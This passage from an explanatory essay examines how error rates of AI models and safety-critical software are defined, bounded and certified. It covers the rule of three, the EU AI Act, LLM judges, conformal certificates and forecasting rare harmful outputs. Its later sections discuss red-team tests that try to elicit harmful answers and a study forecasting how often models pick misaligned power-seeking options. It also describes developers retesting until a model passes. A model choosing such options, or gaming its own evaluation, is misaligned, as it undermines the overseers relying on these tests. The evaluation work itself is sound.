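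so the questions that the model got right don't appear in it at all. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the quiz to penalise wrong guesses, because most benchmarks reward guessing.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it didn't get right. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra, and it got 79% right. Astra must therefore have failed on more than 21% of the questions and answered more than 12% of all questions wrongly. If its accuracy was 70%, for example, it answered about 18% wrongly.

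Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. Its published scores imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is 57% of those it didn't get right.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. A model that answers a fifth of questions correctly and declines most of the others could have a rate of 10% and be wrong on 8% of all questions. A model that answers 95% correctly and never declines would have a rate of 100% but be wrong on only 5% of all questions.

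Even specialists confuse the two denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator for the 88% is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

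Neither percentage is an error rate for everyday use, because the questions are not a random sample of what people ask.

### What "minimal" could mean

Suppose the developer promises that the model's error rate is "minimal". Whether that is true depends on what "minimal" means and on whether the promise covers groups of patients as well as the overall average. Say 1,000 of the 20,000 urgent messages come from patients who write English as a second language. If the model misses 120 of these (12%) and 180 of the other 19,000 (0.9%), the total is still 300 misses, an average of 1.5%.

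"Minimal" might mean the lowest rate anyone can achieve. A model can achieve a miss rate of zero by marking every message as urgent, but the nurses would then have to read a million messages. The promise therefore makes sense only with a limit on false alarms, and even then the best available model may not be good enough. The promise also gives the developer a reason to neglect the smaller group, because lowering the miss rate by half a percentage point prevents 95 misses among the larger group's 19,000 messages but only 5 among the smaller group's 1,000.

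British safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that a precaution is required unless the sacrifice it involves is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. At the clinic, a nurse could read the 50,000 messages about which the model is least certain. At a minute each, this takes 833 hours a year. If it catches 200 of the misses, the nurse spends about four hours on each, which is hardly disproportionate. Reading another 200,000 messages might catch 40 more, at 83 hours each, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is disproportionate.

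This test can help the smaller group if someone knows about the problem. If those patients send 50,000 messages a year, a nurse could read all of them and prevent 120 misses, with about seven hours of reading for each miss prevented.

A developer might instead promise that the model does no worse than a competent human. This is appealing because the clinic's alternative is a nurse who also gets tired and misses things. If experienced nurses miss 2% of urgent messages, or 400 a year, and the model misses 300, the model passes. But second-language patients would still be better off without it if nurses miss 3% of their urgent messages and the model misses 12%. The comparison also depends on which nurse the certifier chooses as the benchmark, since one who reads 50 messages a day may do much better than one who reads 1,000.

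A fixed limit, such as "at most 1% of urgent messages missed", is the easiest promise to check. The clinic's model would fail it. Another model that missed 190 urgent messages, all from second-language patients, would pass, even though it missed 19% of that group's urgent messages. The certifier can prevent this by applying the limit to each group separately. But each group then needs its own sample of urgent messages, and the list of groups has no natural end.

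Combining these seems better than using any one alone. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, it expects the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The clinic could use the nurses' miss rate in each group as a ceiling, then look for practicable ways to reduce the model's miss rate further. Its current model would exceed the ceiling for second-language patients, despite its good average.

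### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Safety engineers often start by setting a maximum acceptable failure rate. For large passenger aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that a design has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided this rate by 100 to get the limit for each one.

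Teaching slides from RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, reproduce a set of targets that Musa proposed for software:

| Impact of one failure | Target failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, over $1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths, about $1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| $1,000 | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| $100 | 10⁻² | 100 hours |
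| $10 | 10⁻¹ | 10 hours |
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |

In every row, the cost of a failure multiplied by the target rate comes to about one dollar per hour. The table therefore sets a fixed limit on a severity-weighted error rate. By that standard, the clinic's 0.034 misses per hour would be acceptable only if the average miss cost less than about $29, and one death among the 300 misses would put the average far above that.

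IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. If a system has to act more than once a year, the standard limits its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The lowest level allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the highest between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. If a system has to act at most once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when it has to act, and the lowest level allows between 1% and 10%.

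The clinic's model shows how much the unit matters. Its miss rate of 1.5% per urgent message would fall within the least demanding level for systems that rarely have to act. But the model receives 20,000 urgent messages a year, so the hourly limit applies, and its 0.034 misses per hour are about 3,400 times that limit. To meet it, the model could miss at most one urgent message in about 228,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the standard was written with individual pieces of equipment in mind, and a model that serves a whole region will accumulate more failures per hour because it handles so many messages.

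Engineers don't usually measure such rates for the software itself, because nobody can run a program for the billions of hours needed to test for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires more thorough development and checking where a failure would do more harm, but it assigns no failure rate to software. IEC 61508 also specifies methods for software according to the safety integrity level required.

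### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, sets no numerical limit on error rates. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

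The Act uses several standards that resemble the different meanings of "minimal". Accuracy must be "appropriate", but systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which sounds more like the lowest achievable error rate. Article 9, on risk management, covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The residual risk after these measures must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. The rule for each hazard should stop a provider from using a low overall risk to justify one serious danger.

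Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* includes the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The severity-weighted formula is one way to calculate risk defined this way. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, but it leaves them to choose thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose.

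The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to estimate the risks of the intended use and those that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The clinic's operating domain is typed English messages from adults, but the developer can easily foresee that a frightened parent will write about a child, or that someone will send a message instead of calling an ambulance. The developer may leave such messages out of the certified error rate but must still include them in the risk assessment.

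These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems for emergency patient triage are in the first category and medical devices are in the second, so the clinic's developer would need legal advice even to find out which deadline applies.

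The Act reasonably sets no single error rate, since it covers both systems that rank job applicants and systems that control machinery, and no one rate would suit both. But Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and software teams and found that the Act offers "limited operational guidance", particularly for systems built on another company's general-purpose model. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate, based on the Act's own categories of risk.

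The duty to declare a metric helps a buyer who checks the denominator. The clinic's developer could truthfully state that the model misses 0.03% of all messages. Article 13 also requires the instructions to report, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. A clinic that knows this can ask for the miss rate per urgent message among second-language patients, which is 12%.

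## How test results put an upper limit on the error rate

That 12% was an assumption. In practice, nobody knows a model's true miss rate, so the certifier has to work out from the test results alone how high it could plausibly be.

### From a clean sample to a bound

In the clinic's test, the model missed nothing in 10,000 random messages. Let *p* be its true error rate per message. Its chance of handling *n* independent messages without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.1%, a clean run of 10,000 would be a fluke of about 1 in 22,000, so the certifier can rule that rate out. If *p* were 0.01%, the chance would be 37%, so that rate remains possible. Certifiers usually draw the line at 5% and solve

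(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean messages, it gives an upper confidence bound of 0.03%, or about 300 misses per million. The model's true miss rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

The 95% describes the method. A model with an error rate above 0.03% has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean sample, so the certifier will rarely accept one by mistake. But a particular model that produces a clean sample doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below 0.03%. If developers only ever submitted models that miss 0.05% of messages, a few would still produce clean samples by chance, and the certifier would be wrong about all of those.

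Only the 200 or so urgent messages in the sample could have produced a miss, so the upper bound on the miss rate for urgent messages is 3/200, or about 1.5%. The sample would contain only about ten urgent messages from patients who write English as a second language, and ten results without a miss can't exclude a miss rate of 26% for that group.

Supporting a target of one miss in a million messages at 95% confidence takes about three million messages without a miss, which is three years of the clinic's traffic. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that supporting a failure probability of 10⁻ˣ takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free tests at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tests, while reducing the failure probability tenfold takes ten times as many.

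Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful answers puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the harm rate. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass 59% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. For a harm rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common failures and that it is unjustified only to use them for rare ones.

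Calculating this limit requires knowing *n*. The 2026 audit *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had published. It points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures. If there were none, the upper limit is 14% for 0 out of 20 and 0.15% for 0 out of 2,000.

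### When the sample contains a failure

Suppose the clinicians had found one miss. The certifier then looks for the error rate at which a sample would contain *at most one* miss only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no misses, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 4.74/*n*. The same method works for larger numbers of misses.

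| Misses in 10,000 messages | Observed rate per million | Upper bound per million | Sample needed for a bound of one in a million, with this many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 100 | 474 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 200 | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 300 | 775 | 7.8 million |

A single miss raises the bound by only 58%. A certifier who expects a good model to fail occasionally should therefore plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses to allow. Many acceptable models will fail a test that allows no misses. For example, a model that misses 100 messages in a million would fail such a test of 10,000 messages 63% of the time, even though its error rate is a third of the upper limit that passing would establish.

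### The chance of another clean run

The clinic would probably rather know how likely the model is to get through next month without failing. The certifier can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but must first assign a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior). The certifier then reweights those probabilities by how likely the test result would be at each rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do this for a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives another *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they give every value of λ the same weight. After the clean run, the weight on λ is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

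chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

The same reasoning, with equal weight on every error rate between 0 and 1, gives the clinic's model an even chance of handling another 10,000 messages without a miss, and about a 1% chance of handling the year's other 990,000 without one.

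Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about a program. They therefore asked what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example where the prior belief is just strong enough, the assessor gives the program a 46% chance before the test, and the test raises this to 50%.

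### What earlier evidence may add

A developer's track record is one possible source of such a belief. Suppose a development method has produced *n* systems and all of them met their target. Again assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will also meet its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the new system falls short. Even this figure assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

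Experts also find it hard to state a whole prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask them for a single statement instead, such as "I am 99% sure that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005". They then assume the worst distribution that fits that statement, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference.

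Before any testing, the worst case is a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

or 21 times the figure the expert was 99% sure of. A little testing helps enormously. Fifty clean demands rule out a system that always fails, and the worst case drops to 0.000573. After that, progress stops. However many clean demands follow, the result never falls below 0.0005, because the expert said nothing about how the 99% is spread below that figure and the method puts all of it at the top.

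The expert can remove this floor by giving some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, with the rest of the statement unchanged, 10,000 demands without a failure lower the worst case to about 3 in a million. Bishop and colleagues think experts might reasonably hold such a belief about a system with very simple functions and some formal verification. The clinic's short program that forwards every message containing "chest pain" could qualify. The same belief would be hard to justify for a neural network that reads free text.

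Bishop and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one quantity may not be the worst case for another. A certifier who wants a conservative estimate of the chance that a system runs for a year without failing has to work out a new worst case, and can't just multiply up the figure for one demand.

Their main example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that regulators assessed in the early 1990s. Its protection software was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis. Statistical testing supported it with high confidence only after the reactor was licensed. The engineers resolved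 the problem by requiring less of the software, and the clinic could do the same with its model by having nurses check some of the messages it marks as routine.

### A test lasting 114 years

Testing can fall far short of confirming that a system meets aviation's reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose maximum allowed probability of failure during a 10-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they note that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

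Even 114 years is optimistic, because it is only the average wait for one failure. By the rule of three, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without failure to support the target at 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that people use seldom and can test fast. If a system receives *K* inputs per hour in use, a mission lasts *t* hours, and each test takes *R* hours, the expected testing time for a failure probability *P* per mission is

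*R* × *K* × *t* / *P*

Fewer inputs per mission mean fewer chances to fail, so each input can have a higher failure probability, which takes fewer tests to check. With a tenth of a second per test, they get these times for the same target:

| Inputs in actual use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
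| 1 per month | 16 days |

They don't think this helps much with real-time systems. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down. Systems that receive inputs less often usually need longer to process each one. Someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

AI models avoid some of these obstacles. The clinic's model gets an urgent message about every 26 minutes, and copying the model costs almost nothing. If each message takes a second, 1,000 copies could label three million messages in 50 minutes. But at a minute each, clinicians would need 50,000 hours to check the labels, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. The exception therefore applies to AI mainly where a computer can check the answers. For example, testers could run billions of tests on a model that writes sorting routines,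 because a computer can easily check that a list is in order.

In their 2011 review, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar view of conventional software. They find the basic message of their original paper still valid, but note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The question then becomes whether the testing equipment and the judge of the answers can be trusted. They also correct a common misquotation, that they had set a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, below which nobody could validate software. They had proposed no such number, and they call the idea that one limit fits every system absurd.

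### Tests that are not independent

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the tests are independent. The clinic's certifier drew messages at random from the whole year, so the tests are independent as long as the model processes each message separately. They would not be independent if the certifier had taken ten messages from each of 1,000 patients, because if the model misreads one message from a patient with an unusual way of writing, it will probably misread that patient's other messages too.

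Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ the correlation between results within a cluster. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 messages count as about 5,300, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.057%. If the model either always or never misses a given patient, ρ is 1, only the 1,000 patients count, and the bound is 0.3%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly for the final figure.

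Nobody knows the correlation between failures, ρ, in advance. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to dependent tests. According to the paper, ignoring even the slightest correlation could, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

When software has a memory, its hours of operation are not independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. That would be more than enough if each hour were an independent trial, but what an operating system does now depends on what it has done since it started. At best, each whole run from start-up to shutdown is one trial. Even whole runs may not be independent, because Linux leaves part of its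 memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. By the same logic, an AI agent that works for a week and remembers what it did has completed one trial, however many steps it took.

This problem is common in tests of AI models. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from its model Claude 2 that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful ones. A reader can calculate a rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not per response, although responses are what users receive.

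### Mistakes by the judge

A clean sample means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the judge catches a share *h* of the real failures, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*h* × *n*). If clinicians overlook one failure in five, the clinic's bound rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%, which is tolerable.

Replacing them with a language model could be much worse. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judge answers in a single call without seeing the correct ones. It approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the task and on which model had answered. If a judge that approves 94% of errors found none in 10,000 messages, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.5%.

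A certifier can measure the judge's mistakes and allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have humans label a small sample and a language model label a large one. The human labels show what share *h* of failures the judge catches and what share *g* of correct answers it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is *e*, the judge will flag a share

*g* + (*h* − *g*) × *e*

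of all answers. The certifier works out this share for the highest acceptable *e*, subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates, and certifies the model if the judge flags less than that.

This method works well when failures are common. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the limit was 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. The method works less well at the clinic's limit of 0.03%. Suppose the judge catches 90% of misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct labels. In 100,000 messages, it would flag 127 from a model at the limit and 100 from a perfect one. To tell the two apart, the certifier must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. By the paper's formula, clinicians would have to label about 40,000 messages to give even a perfect model a 50% chance of passing, four times as many as they read in the direct test. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that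 their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the case to a human if it is still unsure. The method guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the judge is wrong on at most a chosen share of the cases it decides itself. Limiting that share does not ensure that the judge catches rare failures. If the clinic's model misses 0.03% of messages, a judge that approved everything would be wrong only 0.03% of the time but would never catch a miss.

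### Testing until something passes

A model that misses 300 messages in a million has a 5% chance of passing the clinic's test. If its developer may try again with a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. The chance is the same if the developer submits ten equally bad models and advertises one that passes. A certifier who keeps reading until 10,000 messages in a row are clean will eventually certify almost any model. A model that misses one message in 1,000 would pass after about 22 million messages, on average.

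The remedy is to set the number of attempts beforehand and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each may have only a 0.5% chance of passing a model whose error rate is at the limit, so each needs about 17,700 clean messages instead of 10,000. Certifiers also need to know about failed attempts, which developers have little reason to report. Feng and colleagues similarly warn against choosing a judge with the same data later used in the test.

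Suppose the clinicians find one miss, and the developer retrains the model until it gets that message right. The other 9,999 results came from the old model, so they don't count as a clean test of the new one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. They see only one way to regain confidence, which is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to a conventional program affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change its answer to any message. The certifier should therefore start counting again from zero, with a fresh sample.

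This makes finding and fixing faults a slow way to reach a low certified rate. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a military-style command and control system to estimate the average time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Their explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair lowers the failure rate by less. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

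### Conformal reliability certificates

Mouzouni's paper also proposes a certificate for language models that requires no access to a model's internals. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee applies to a set of possible answers instead of a single answer.

The certifier asks the model each question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. For a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers, the certifier notes how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer is. With 500 questions and a target of 90% reliability, the certifier sorts the 500 ranks from lowest to highest and takes the 451st. If that rank is 1, the user gets only the most frequent answer to each new question, and if it is 2, the user gets the top two.

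If the new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its rank is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places in the sorted list. The rank therefore has at least a 451 in 501 chance, or just over 90%, of being no higher than the chosen rank. This holds however bad the model is, since a worse model produces longer lists of answers.

Sometimes none of the ten answers is acceptable. Mouzouni handles this by adding a final entry to each ranking, a flag that means "perhaps none of these". With this entry, the method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the user gets either a set containing an acceptable answer or the flag, where α is the chosen failure allowance (10% in the example).

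The flag can be very indiscriminate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4.1's sets contained the right answer for 83.8% of questions. Counting flagged questions as successes raised this to 98.0%, but 88.6% of questions were flagged. When the chosen rank is 2, every question on which all ten answers agree is flagged, even if the model answered it correctly.

Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", which is roughly the share of calibration questions for which the most frequent answer was acceptable. Across five tests and five models, it ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. The level is an estimate, not a lower bound, and Mouzouni calculates that it overstates the true figure 40% to 47% of the time. The paper also gives 95% lower bounds, which are 1.5 to 8.5 points lower. The 96.8% figure is based on labels from GPT-4.1, which was grading its own answers.

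Conformal certificates still require data. With *n* calibration questions, the lowest failure rate they can certify is 1/(*n* + 1), so certifying one failure in a million takes 999,999 questions with known answers. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. At the clinic, where only 2% of messages are urgent, a model that called every message routine would get a 95% certificate with no flags. Calibrating on only the 200 urgent messages would reveal the problem, but the lowest failure rate that could be certified would then be 1 in 201.

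## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

All the limits so far come from counting failures, but a clean test has no failures to count. The more people use a system, the more failures can occur despite a clean test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A clean random sample of 10,000 would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 0.03%, or 750,000 failures a day. If the true rate were one in a million, 99% of such samples would be clean, yet users would encounter 2,500 failures a day.

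Testers can learn more from the same queries if they measure how close the model comes to failing on each one.

### Asking the same question many times

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model responds to that query with a given behaviour. Because the model's outputs vary, a tester can estimate this probability by sending the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears.

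If the model's labels are partly random, the certifier can run each of the 200 or so urgent messages in the clinic's sample 1,000 times. The model might get 197 of them right every time but mark the other three as not urgent in 10%, 5% and 1% of runs. A single pass through all 200 would then have an 85% chance of showing no misses (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99). But if the sample is typical, the model would miss about 16 of the year's 20,000 urgent messages. Repeating the runs removes the uncertainty caused by randomness in the model's outputs, but not the uncertainty from which messages the certifier happened to draw.

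Small probabilities add up over many uses. If a query has elicitation probability *p* and people send it *n* times, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, a tester who asks ten times will almost certainly see no failure. After 10,000 uses the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. For a mixture of queries, the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ becomes the product of 1 − *p* over all the queries. Jones and colleagues call the resulting chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk. They found that it can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

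Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small language models with public weights 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get round safety training. For the single answer, the model picked its most likely next token at every step. For the repeated answers, it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities.

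| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the automated judge that scored the answers. A judge that randomly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model evaluated the answers.

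### Extending a line to larger volumes

Users will send queries that testers never tried, however often testers repeat their own. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than anyone has tested. Their method has five steps.

1. Draw *m* test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive, and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
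2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher *p* gives a higher score. For example, one in a million gives −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22 and one half gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share *S* of all queries that score at least as high. For the highest score this is about 1/*m*, for the second about 2/*m*, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
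5. To forecast for *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that, according to the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is two-thirds because the exponent goes from −6 to −4.

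| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (within the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (within the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the tail is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. That is a reason to try the line, but only experiments can show whether it works.

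In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers then measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with one fixed sentence containing that information. A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate this without sampling. The researchers split the queries into small sets for testing and large sets that stood in for actual use, then made a forecast from each small set and compared it with the result from the large one.

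When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Over all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, whereas an unbiased method's would be too low half the time. Jones and colleagues compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

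A model can give harmful information in many ways besides the fixed sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also forecasts how often a model would choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. It highlights an average error of 0.05 in the worst-case probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no set of instructions in the test has made the bad option more likely than not. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage.

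### When the tail changes shape

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The prediction fails if it extends into a layer of much colder water. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude because they needed to be able to check their predictions, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

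Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

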